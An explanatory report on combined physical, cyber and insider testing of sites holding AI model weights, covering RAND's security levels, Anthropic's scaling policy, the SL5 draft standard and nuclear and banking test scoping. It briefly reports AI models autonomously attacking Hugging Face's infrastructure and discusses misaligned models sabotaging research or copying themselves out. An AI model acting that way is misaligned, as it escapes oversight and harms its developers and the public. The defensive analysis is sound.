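# Combined physical, cyber and insider testing of facilities that hold dangerous AI model weights

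## Why dangerous model weights call for tests that cross disciplines

A full-spectrum test is an authorised attack, or a linked set of attacks, on an organisation's buildings, its computers and the people it trusts. Nuclear regulators, financial supervisors and governments have long run parts of such tests, each against the threats they know best. Companies that build the most capable AI models now have a similar problem, because much of what a thief would want from them is in one digital object, the model's weights, which the thief could reach by entering a building, breaking into a network or working through an employee.

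### What a thief gets

Weights are the numbers that a model learns during training. They are stored in files, and anyone who has the files and suitable computers can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* why these files deserve more protection than most of what an AI company owns. Producing them takes enormous amounts of computing, data and research. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but put the computing cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). These prices are old by now, but the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running a stolen one matters more than the exact figures. A thief also needs the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its parts, but might be able to infer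 it from the weights.

A developer that serves its model over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but none of those controls work on a stolen copy. How much harm a theft causes depends on the model, and RAND does not settle which models are dangerous enough to need this protection. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure, and days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). Nobody had stolen those models, but a thief who did would have models capable of similar attacks, and the developer would have no way to shut them down.

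The developer also cannot get a leaked copy back. RAND knows of one leading model, and perhaps a second, that leaked irretrievably, and it cites press accounts of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Once a model is public, guarding any one copy serves no purpose.

Measurement error can hide a small theft of plutonium, but operators can detect a large one by measuring their stock and comparing it with their records. The authorities can then look for the missing material and may be able to recover it. Someone who copies model weights leaves the original unchanged, so an inventory would show nothing missing. The only traces are indirect, such as access records or unusual traffic leaving the network. The largest models fill terabytes, which RAND expects to make copying easier to spot or block. But RAND also notes that most advanced persistent threats, the skilled and patient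 intruders who often work for states, stay in place for years before anyone discovers them. A developer therefore can't treat the absence of known thefts as good evidence that its defences work, and someone has to test them.

### What different tests can show

Testing a facility's defenses can mean several quite different activities. A vulnerability scan is a program that compares machines with a catalogue of known flaws. Scans are cheap, and RAND cites survey data in which they detected known vulnerabilities or other security issues on roughly 40 percent of websites. A clean scan shows that the machines it reached lack the flaws in the catalogue, but it is no evidence about unpublished flaws or about whether an intruder could talk their way past the receptionist.

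In a penetration test, people try to break into an agreed target, such as one application or one building, within an agreed time. If they succeed, they show that an attacker could exploit a weakness and gain something by it, which an automated scan can't establish. The method's main weakness is its limited scope, because a company might pass separate tests of its application and its building while nobody examines a route that runs through both.

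In a red-team exercise, an organisation authorises a group of people, the red team, to act as attackers. The red team receives an objective, called the flag, and chooses how to reach it. The blue team, the staff and suppliers who defend the organisation, usually do not know about the exercise, so it tests the organisation as well as its equipment. It shows, for example, whether anyone notices a strange login and whether the warning reaches someone who can act on it before the red team reaches the flag. Red teaming is slow and expensive, and it finds only a few of the possible routes. If a red team fails, the exercise shows only that this team failed with the time and money it had. It is hard to know how far that result applies to a better-funded attacker.

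Force-on-force exercises come from the nuclear industry. In these exercises, a trained team simulates an armed attack on a site while the guards try to stop it. This gives direct evidence of whether guards would arrive in time, and in sufficient strength, against attackers willing to use violence. Scans, penetration tests and ordinary red teaming give little evidence on this question. The exercises give almost no evidence of how well the weights are protected against a thief who never visits the site.

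A full-spectrum test has the same single goal as red teaming, but testers may also use physical entry and trusted staff to reach it. Whether a company needs a test this broad depends on how real attackers could get to the weights.

### RAND's map of the threat

Most of the vocabulary in this field comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*. Sella Nevo and five colleagues interviewed 32 experts from national security, the security industry and AI companies, and combined their views with published evidence. Their list has 38 attack vectors, which are distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. They included a vector if there was evidence of its real use, if several experts said that such evidence existed but was not public, or if most of the experts who commented on it judged it new but likely.

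The vectors fall into nine categories. Fifteen belong to four categories that most people would call hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising existing credentials, undermining the access control system itself, and bypassing the primary security system altogether. Another fifteen involve unauthorised physical access, supply chain attacks or human intelligence (getting at the weights through people). The remaining eight are either AI-specific attacks or what RAND calls nontrivial access to data or networks. Physical access has seven vectors, more than any other category.

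Some vectors are far easier or more common than others, so their number does not measure risk. But RAND concludes from the list that vectors in separate categories can be independent routes to the weights, so extra spending against one category does not make up for a gap in another. For example, a company could test its network thoroughly every quarter and still learn nothing about the security of its suppliers or its loading dock.

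The interviews contain a further reason to test across disciplines. RAND's experts largely agreed about how feasible the digital attacks were. They gave widely varying answers on physical access, suppliers and human intelligence, and their views diverged more for strong attackers than for weak ones. RAND scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each kind of attacker, but those scores are a rough centre of expert opinion, and where opinion is this scattered a test result is worth more than another interview. On insiders the experts did converge: they considered them a significant source of risk that warrants significant effort. (An insider is anyone whose authorised access or knowledge could be misused, by choice or under pressure.)

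### Five attackers and five levels

RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can likely thwart an OC3 operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints both sets of definitions. RAND also gives a benchmark for each security level, which lists the minimum measures experts think a system would need. The levels are cumulative, and higher levels call for more testing.

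| Level | Attacker | Approximate upper size of the operation | Testing that the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Internal review at least once a year |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Review and penetration test by an accredited outside organisation; rewards for people who report flaws |
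| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | Continuous penetration testing; penetration tests of physical access and facilities; an elite outside red team |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Red-teaming of the physical site that holds the weights; testers with a record against foreign intelligence services; trial attempts to get data out of the protected environment |
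| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Proactive search for crucial undiscovered flaws |

A test team made up only of hackers, however good, would simulate only part of an OC4 attacker. RAND describes OC4's 100 people as experienced in a variety of professions, and names human intelligence gathering and physical operations alongside cybersecurity. In OC3, RAND groups criminal gangs with disgruntled employees because defending against them costs about the same, but it acknowledges that the measures overlap only partly. A company that wants evidence of SL3 therefore has to test against both, since a good result against a gang is little evidence of protection against an employee.

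The SL3 benchmark partly meets this need. The outside red team gets substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and employee credentials for testing insider threats. It can also request any further access it needs to test other parts of the system. The credentials give the team an insider's access, but they don't reproduce the insider's friendships or the chance that a colleague notices something wrong.

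RAND also asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if its designers believe it would hold even if every other layer failed. Testers are to attack each layer separately, and RAND treats the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system's security.

RAND included "advanced third-party red-teaming that reasonably simulates relevant threat actors" among eight urgent priorities for AI developers. It judged most of the eight feasible within about a year, and found in 2024 that frontier developers had not yet comprehensively implemented them. Under the attacker definitions, the relevant actors include spies and employees, so simulating them is demanding.

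Still, the benchmark lists the facility penetration test and the elite red team as separate items, and a company could complete both without combining them. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo later proposed something closer to a full-spectrum test. The US government would run quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems, led by the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA. The teams would use undisclosed software flaws, physical intrusion, social engineering (the manipulation of staff) and insider credentials. Nevo favors government teams on the grounds that commercial penetration testers cannot replicate the most advanced state techniques. The proposal leaves most of the practical detail to whoever would carry it out.

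RAND says its benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Its experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over minor details of SL3. Above SL3, they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A claim to have reached SL4 or SL5 therefore rests on a contested list of measures, which is a reason to give more weight to what happened when capable people attacked the system.

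People use the scale to rate companies anyway. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a *Financial Times* story from December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. This account is second-hand and its sources are anonymous. If they are right, the two companies are near the level at which RAND's benchmark first calls for penetration tests of facilities and red-team tests of insider threats.

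The outlook for SL5, the highest security level, has also changed. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time, and Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since offered a design for sites that run finished models, which its authors believe developers could build today from proven technology. The design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Someone still needs to build a prototype of such a design and test it by attacking it.

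### Secrets that do not fit on a server

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the scale from weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They keep the nine categories and list 44 vectors, six of them new. Insights are much harder to contain than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but techniques exist in code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories, and some valuable ones are short enough to explain at a party.

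Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a stolen insight helps the thief build better models for years, provided the thief has the computers and engineers to use it. Theft of weights is easier to test, because the tester has a definite object to reach and can tell exactly when the attack has succeeded.

Even for weights, RAND's benchmark entries on red-teaming are only a few lines each, and a company that tried to act on them would soon need more detail. It would have to decide who should do the testing, given that the testers will learn how to reach the weights. It would also have to decide which attackers and targets the tests should cover, and whether to run one exercise or several. And it would have to give regulators, governments and others outside the company a reason to believe the result.

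## What AI developers have promised to test and what rules require

RAND's benchmarks are voluntary. Whether a developer allows simulated attacks on its buildings, networks and staff depends on the promises in its safety policy, the standards it chooses to adopt and the law. A developer can change its policy at any time, so the date of a promise matters.

### Anthropic's two lists

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from the company's Claude models. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever other companies do from those it thinks every leading developer would have to take to keep the risks reliably low. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the second group unilaterally, because if one careful developer paused to build strong protections while others carried on,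 the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Three of the policy's capability thresholds bear directly on stolen weights.

| What the model can do | What Anthropic plans for itself | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its current protections, called ASL-3, or improve on them | A strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe; precautions against opportunistic theft |
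| Stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses of the model | The same argument for well-resourced groups; security roughly at RAND's SL4, depending on who the attackers are |
| Automate AI research, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Ambitious security research; central logs of all critical development work, which AI searches for threats, including insiders | The same argument for teams backed by leading states; security roughly at SL4; protection against insiders with the most access, up to the chief executive |

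Nothing in the middle column requires Anthropic to let anyone attack its buildings or its network. The right-hand column comes closer, because RAND's benchmark for SL4 includes red-teaming the site that holds the weights and making trial attempts to get data out. A developer that took "roughly SL4" literally would have to do both. But Anthropic asks for a strong argument, and for future models it has dropped lists of required controls, which it found too rigid. A list from 2024 may indeed be out of date by 2026, but a company can write a persuasive argument without anyone having tested its security. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly over what counts as good risk assessment, and it would like third parties, such as regulators or independent auditors, to judge whether the arguments are good enough.

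In the policy, "red-teaming" means attempts to get a model past its safeguards and attempts to fool the company's methods for auditing its models. An October 2026 entry in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks a goal called "World-class internal red-teaming" as complete. The company had built an automated system that searches for ways around the filters that block help with biological weapons, and had compared its findings with those of outside bug hunters. This work is useful, but it doesn't show whether someone could carry a copy of the weights out of the building.

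### The insiders that ASL-3 left out

Anthropic put the ASL-3 protections into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they are meant to make the models harder to use for catastrophic harm and to stop anyone from obtaining the weights illicitly.

The same month, Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves that the standard's security measures had to stop. Until then the company had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning insiders whom a state has recruited or coerced. From 14 May 2025 it excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. The policy counted insiders as sophisticated if they had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access.

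Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The weapons threat that ASL-3 addresses involves many people getting an unguarded model, which the company thought more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft. It added that relatively few employees might be able to steal the model, so they added little to the risk. It said the main danger from automated AI research was sabotage by the AI systems themselves, which generally does not depend on stolen weights.

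The first argument holds only if the thief does not share the stolen copy. An employee who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model. One capable employee would be enough to steal the weights, so the number of such employees matters less than it seems. RAND's experts considered insiders a significant source of risk and would probably not have accepted the exclusion for a model whose theft could do serious harm.

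A red team that tested ASL-3 as Anthropic wrote it in May 2025 could leave out the people best placed to take the weights, and the company could still report a pass in good faith. Anyone reading that result would also need a list of the attackers excluded from the test. Version 3.4 still uses the ASL-3 label for the company's present protections, but it no longer contains the standard that defined which attackers were in scope. It recommends that the industry eventually protect weights even against a developer's own chief executive.

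### What outsiders get to check

In October 2024 Anthropic described plans that came nearer to a full-spectrum test, covering physical, cyber and insider attacks. It intended to work with a range of outside red-team and penetration-testing experts to simulate sophisticated attacks, including attacks by insiders and through the software supply chain. Under a separate heading, it planned to sweep its premises for surveillance devices and intruders and to red-team its physical security. But Anthropic called the plans non-binding, did not say how often it would run the tests, and did not propose combining the physical tests with the digital ones.

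The 2026 policy relies on outside readers instead. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that must describe the security measures protecting each model and discuss how effective they are, but need not include any test results. The first under the new system, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon as "very low but not negligible" and counted controls against weight theft among the protections. Confidence in that rating depends partly on whether skilled attackers have tested those controls.

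Anthropic says it will work towards regular outside review of these reports, as an experiment. It must complete a review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The reviewers receive a nearly complete copy and have 30 days to comment on its reasoning and redactions. They must have experience evaluating dangerous AI capabilities and no financial interest in the company. The policy does not require experience in breaking into buildings or networks, and it does not give reviewers the right to attempt either.

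The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also request a review. It had not done so when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. By design, that review does not consider whether the security works. All of these checks can catch a weak argument or a skipped step, but a reviewer working from documents has little chance of discovering that a guard lets people in without checking them.

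### OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025

According to Nevo's essay for the Institute for Progress, Google DeepMind planned, as of 2025, to raise its security to SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. RAND's benchmarks call for tests of facilities and insider threats only from SL3, so a developer aiming for SL2 would have no reason under that scale to run them.

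According to Nevo, OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures, benchmarks or processes, even for models that significantly raised the likelihood of biological or chemical terrorism. Nevo was arguing for a large government programme and led the work on the scale that the essay uses to measure the companies, which may have influenced the assessment. The assessment is also more than a year old, and companies revise these policies often; Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

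Anthropic's policy commits it to making a significant effort to match a competitor's protection if it has strong evidence that the protection is significantly better against the risks Anthropic prioritises, and if it could match it at similar or lower cost. A developer that ran serious tests across buildings, networks and staff, and published enough to show that they reduced the risk, might therefore put some pressure on Anthropic to follow. This commitment does not oblige Anthropic to delay a model in the meantime.

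### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to turn the top level of RAND's scale into specific requirements. It is a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026) from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that began work in March 2025 and draws on about 100 technical specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. The contributors thanked in the draft include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. Being thanked does not imply endorsement, and no company has to follow the draft.

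The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as secure buildings, new chips and the capacity to vet staff, and this focus affects what it includes on testing.

Its attacker is the strongest on RAND's scale, the state operation with 1,000 people, up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company close to fully automating AI research, whose models a rival state would badly want to steal or disable. They aim to prevent sabotage as well as theft, and the assets they want to protect include the weights, research software, the data that goes into models and the models' outputs. They also treat a misaligned AI model, one that might sabotage research or copy itself out, as a kind of insider,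 but leave specific measures against it to later versions.

The requirements fall into five streams, and each contains claims that a tester could check.

In the network stream, the company cuts the whole SL5 network off from outside networks. Inside it, "weight enclaves" hold the systems that work directly with the weights, and hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The limit is meant to make copying a whole model impractically slow, even if nobody notices the attempt. At an illustrative 100 kilobytes a second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 230 days. Thiergart and colleagues do not set the limit, which depends on the size of the model, and they acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

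For physical security, the draft adapts ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold some of its most sensitive information. It requires alarms, shielding against stray electronic signals, and double-door entrances that stop one person from following another in. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the material. Response time is perhaps the easiest of the draft's requirements to test, since it needs little more than a timed drill.

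The machine stream concerns AI chips, which should keep the weights secret even if an attacker controls the computer around them or has physical possession of the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues judged that commercial chips still had gaps in early 2026, and noted that the manufacturers' threat models exclude physical attacks. A company that relies on these chips would therefore need its own testers to examine what happens after an intruder reaches the rack, because it can't assume that the supplier has done so.

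The personnel stream sorts staff into five levels of vetting and monitoring, but doesn't settle whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help. The supply chain stream covers hardware suppliers and incoming data, which someone could have doctored to corrupt a model. Staff hold that data in a separate area for screening, though the draft acknowledges that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

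### What the draft requires by way of attack

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an overlay on a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. For each control they selected, they reproduce NIST's text word for word and add their own guidance. Penetration testing appears only in the reproduced text, as one of several techniques for developers checking custom software, buyers assessing a component and organisations trying to stop data from leaving. It is not compulsory in any of these three cases. The draft also does not require a red team.

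The draft's control on exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data, comes closest to requiring a test attack. Organisations must conduct exfiltration tests, but the draft sets no frequency, so each organisation chooses its own. They must also examine a sample of AI chips before accepting delivery, to confirm that the chips keep the host computer out of protected memory, produce valid proofs of their identity and reject unsigned firmware. These tests of single defences are worthwhile, but they can't show whether an intruder could get around several defences by combining a building pass with a stolen login.

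NIST's full catalogue has controls for penetration testing, red-team exercises and attempts to enter a facility, but the draft overlay includes none of them. Thiergart and colleagues describe the overlay as partial, say that SL5 will also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, and promise to map those later, so the omission should not be read as a judgement that such tests are unnecessary. The overlay also focuses on work to start years ahead, and a company can hire a red team far faster than it can put up a shielded building, so red teams were unlikely to be included. A company could still meet every requirement in version 0.1 without running any of these tests.

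The draft is weaker still on accreditation, because the company's own chief security officer or site security manager confirms that a site meets the physical requirements. Under the intelligence community's system, a government body accredits the room. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether the company's own sign-off gives meaningful assurance. RAND's benchmarks are stricter, since they include outside testing from SL2 upwards.

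### What the law requires

Nevo's essay for IFP gives two reasons why companies on their own will spend too little on security. First, they would bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromised model. For example, if a foreign state planted a hidden weakness for use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits would not suffer. Second, a company that spends heavily while its competitors do not is at a disadvantage. Both reasons support binding rules, and Anthropic gives much the same explanation as the second for not committing to its industry-wide list.

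California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes some promises binding. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. But the law lets developers choose which attackers to plan for, which defences to use and which tests to run. It would require a company to carry out a yearly break-in test of its data centres only if the company's framework promised one, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise only to "maintain appropriate security". Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so California cannot automatically enforce the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes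 a broadly similar approach.

The EU's AI Act imposes a more direct duty on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, who must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act does not define "adequate". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories to its safety and security chapter must state which attackers their defences should stop. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders who do not work for a state, though a signatory could still argue about which insiders it means.

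### Estimates of where the leading companies stand

No public register shows which security level a developer has reached. There are only a few estimates, most of them from people close to RAND's scale. In 2024 RAND found that the measures it considered urgent were not yet fully in place. In 2025 Nevo wrote for IFP that the United States was still years away from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states. The SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 implies a similar view. The most specific estimate is an anonymous one that Faisal relayed in December 2026, which put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

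These estimates are consistent but not independent, and the public cannot learn from them what a test team tried or how far it got. The rating "just below SL3" is also ambiguous. RAND's benchmark for SL3 includes testing, so a company could fall short because its defences are weak or because it has not yet tested them.

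## Choosing the adversary, the targets and the limits of the test

Before a red team plans a test, someone has to decide which attacker it will imitate, what it should try to reach and what it must leave alone. These decisions, which testers call scoping, largely determine what the result will mean. Keeping out a burglar shows much less about a data centre's security than keeping out a foreign intelligence service, but a company could truthfully report either as a successful test.

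Nuclear regulators and financial supervisors have both published rules for scoping, and they differ most over who chooses the attacker.

### One attacker for every nuclear site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, describes in its regulations the attackers that a site's defences must be able to defeat. These general descriptions, called design basis threats, have been in the rules since 1979, and the NRC revises them when threats change. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, every power plant must be able to stop sabotage that would release radiation. Two fuel plants that handle highly enriched uranium or similar material must also be able to stop theft of that material.

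The public text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die and who operate in one or more groups, with automatic weapons, explosives and vehicles. An insider may help them by passing information or by joining the attack. The threats also include vehicle bombs, an "internal threat" and a cyber attack, so a single definition covers buildings, computers and staff. However, most of the text is about the armed assault, and the entry on computers consists only of the words "a cyber attack".

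The text also doesn't specify how many attackers, or how large a bomb, a site must be able to stop. Those details are in "adversary characteristics documents", which contain classified and other protected information and are not public, according to the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005), a proposed revision of the rule. An AI developer could similarly publish the class of attacker, perhaps using RAND's scale, and keep the details for the people running the test. Outsiders would then know roughly what a good result meant, but they would have to trust that the secret details matched the published class.

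A design basis threat also limits what a site has to do. The US Congressional Research Service (2012) described it as the most severe attack that a plant's guards must be able to repel. In 2007, after Congress had told the NRC what to consider in a revision, the agency began to assume that attackers could work in several teams and enter at more than one point. Papers from the NRC's vote on that revision describe the design basis threat as the features that private guards should reasonably have to defend against. It therefore depends partly on what it is fair to ask of a company, and a site that meets it in full could still fall to a stronger force.

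Operators can appeal to this limit. Before a force-on-force exercise, NRC inspectors spend a week touring the site, studying its defensive plan and running tabletop drills, and then write the scenarios. The operator has two weeks (three from 2027) to challenge any part of them as unrealistic, short of detail or beyond the design basis threat. Such a dispute would be hard to settle if nobody had described the attacker in writing beforehand.

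A regulator that defines the attacker sites must defend against can also weaken that attacker. In June 2026 the NRC proposed to rewrite its security rules, following an executive order that directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to "credible risks". The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates that the package would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for the industry, while keeping security adequate. *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, disputes that security would remain adequate. The group says guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that could release more radiation than the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, although protection against theft of certain reactor fuels would become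 stricter. If the group is right, a site could get the same test result under the new rules while protecting the public against fewer attacks. Anyone comparing results from different years therefore needs to know which attacker each test assumed.

### An attacker for each financial firm

TIBER-EU, European financial supervisors' framework for covert tests on live systems, starts from intelligence about who is likely to attack a particular firm. EU law requires selected banks, payment firms, exchanges, insurers and others to undergo such tests, called threat-led penetration tests. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed rules, which follow TIBER-EU closely. A small control team inside the firm manages the test and keeps it secret from everyone else there. A test manager from the supervising authority checks that the firm follows the rules.

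The intelligence comes in two reports. The first is a general report on a country's whole financial sector. It describes which criminals and states threaten the sector, how they work, which firms and services matter most, and which weaknesses are common. The European Central Bank's (ECB's) *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) strongly recommends this report but does not require it. A public authority, an industry body or both together can produce it, and the national intelligence agency may check it. Many firms can use the same report, so nobody has to pay for this research again at each test.

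The second report is about one firm. An outside company, the threat intelligence provider, spends roughly four to six weeks studying who might attack the firm and what they could find out about it. The provider looks for information such as leaked passwords and employees' online posts, and covers the firm's premises where relevant. The ECB advises the firm to give the provider an overview of the systems in scope, the firm's own list of threats and examples of recent attacks, because the provider has less time than a real attacker and must obey the law.

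The provider then proposes several scenarios, each with its own attacker and methods. The head of the control team chooses at least three, after hearing from the provider, the testers and the test manager. One must involve a loss of confidentiality, one a loss of integrity (someone tampers with data) and one a loss of availability (a service stops). The supervising authority must approve the finished report before the testers write their plan of attack.

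This gives the firm a more current and specific attacker than a regulation could provide. But banks that face different attackers can't easily compare results, and the ECB does not treat the test as pass or fail.

The method also depends on a good record of past attacks. The ECB wants scenarios to be realistic rather than just theoretically possible, and it allows only one of the three to involve a threat with no basis in current intelligence. That may suit banks, which thieves have been attacking for a long time. Few thefts of AI model weights are public, so a developer that applied the same rule strictly would leave out some of the attackers it has most reason to fear. RAND's looser rule for its list of attack vectors, which also admitted new but likely ones, seems better suited to a young industry. RAND's work could also partly serve as a general threat report for AI developers, but it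 dates from 2024, and the ECB expects a general report to change as new attackers and methods appear.

The two methods can be combined. A regulator, or several developers acting together, could set a minimum level of attacker that everyone must test against, and each developer could add scenarios from its own threat intelligence. The California and EU rules described earlier leave developers wide freedom to choose the attacker.

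### A catalogue of approved scenarios

The US Department of Energy, which owns nuclear weapons sites, keeps a catalogue of approved scenarios for each site. At each site, a vulnerability assessment team writes the scenarios and a designated federal security official approves them. The department's assessors choose a scenario from the catalogue when they test the site. Each scenario stays in the catalogue until it no longer applies. The NRC learned this in a working group with the department's nuclear security agency and a Defense Department agency, which began comparing their exercises in 2024. The group found that the three agencies' methods largely agreed but that they used threat-based scenarios differently.

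A catalogue has practical advantages. The people who write it know the site, and they can argue about what is realistic at leisure instead of in the fortnight before an exercise. Assessors can also repeat a scenario after the site has fixed a weakness and see whether the fix works. On the other hand, a scenario written three years ago may describe a building that has since changed, and staff may come to know the list. (Whether the tested organisation should write scenarios at all is a question of independence, which a later section takes up.)

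NRC staff thought the Energy Department's process did not precisely fit their own inspections, because the department tests government facilities. An AI company would face the same difficulty. A federal official approves each scenario at an Energy Department site, but a private developer would have to find someone outside the company with enough knowledge and authority to do this.

### From targets to flags

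Nuclear exercises use target sets. The NRC defines a target set as the minimum combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably lead to significant damage to the reactor core, or to the loss of the water that covers spent fuel. Suppose either of two pumps could keep a reactor cool. Losing one would do no serious harm, so both pumps belong to the same target set. In an exercise, a trained team called the mock adversary force tries to simulate the destruction of everything in the set. If one pump survives, the NRC can judge the defence effective, even if the attackers got far into the plant.

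Target sets work differently for model weights. A saboteur has to destroy every item in a target set, whereas a thief needs only one complete copy of a model. If a developer keeps copies in four places, each is a separate target, and even perfect protection of three would not prevent theft of the model if the fourth is easy to take. The idea of a minimum combination is still useful within each copy. For example, an encrypted file is worthless without its key, so the file and key together make one target set. A developer using this method would first list all its copies, including backups and any that suppliers hold.

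Under TIBER-EU, the firm first lists its critical or important functions, meaning activities whose disruption would seriously damage its finances, its services or its ability to meet its legal duties. The ECB suggests ten at most as a rule of thumb. Under the European Commission's rules, the firm then decides which functions to include in the test by considering, among other things, how much the financial system depends on each one, how easily someone else could perform it and where it is located. The firm must explain why it leaves any function out.

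Next, the firm lists the systems behind each function, with the people and processes they depend on, and sets at least one flag for each system in scope. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Guidance* (2025) gives an example for payments between banks. One system is the gateway to SWIFT, the network that banks use to exchange payment messages. Testers reach its integrity flag by demonstrating the theft of funds through changed account details. They reach another flag, for availability, by demonstrating that they could disrupt the bank's internal SWIFT infrastructure. Under the guidance, every flag should specify the kind of harm it represents and what has to happen for everyone to agree that the testers have reached it.

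All this goes into a scope document, due within six months of the authority's notice that a test will take place. The firm's management body and the authority must both approve it. The Dutch central bank's form, the *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document* (De Nederlandsche Bank, 2026), asks for wording that senior managers can follow. It also asks firms to use code names and leave out details that could reveal who they are. Directors can't take responsibility for a list they don't understand, and a document that names a firm's most valuable systems would be useful to a real attacker.

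Testers may not attack every function in the scope document, because the intelligence and the chosen scenarios determine which functions they target. Flags can also change, though during the attack the head of the control team and the test manager must approve any change to the flags or the scope. To know what a test covered, a reader therefore needs the final scenarios as well as the original scope.

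### A developer that leases its data centre

Suppose an AI developer's researchers work in its own office, but its models run in a data centre leased from another firm. TIBER-EU's steps would apply fairly well, but its definition of a critical function would not. That definition depends mainly on disruption, and a thief who copies the weights may disrupt nothing. The developer would have to define critical functions by the harm their failure could do to other people as well as to the company.

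An extract from its scope document might then look like this.

| Function | Owner in the company | Outside parties to name | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing finished models and backups | Head of infrastructure | Data-centre operator; backup supplier | Show that a complete set of weights could leave the company's control |
| Running models for customers | Head of operations | Data-centre operator; any cloud supplier | Show the same for a copy in use |
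| Training and updating models | Head of research | Companies that maintain the machines | Show that an unauthorised change could reach a model in use |
| Controlling entry to the machine halls | Head of physical security | Data-centre operator; guard company; building owner | Show that an unauthorised person could be in a restricted area unchallenged |
| Granting and removing staff access | Head of security | Vetting company | Show that someone with no current need could have access to the weights |

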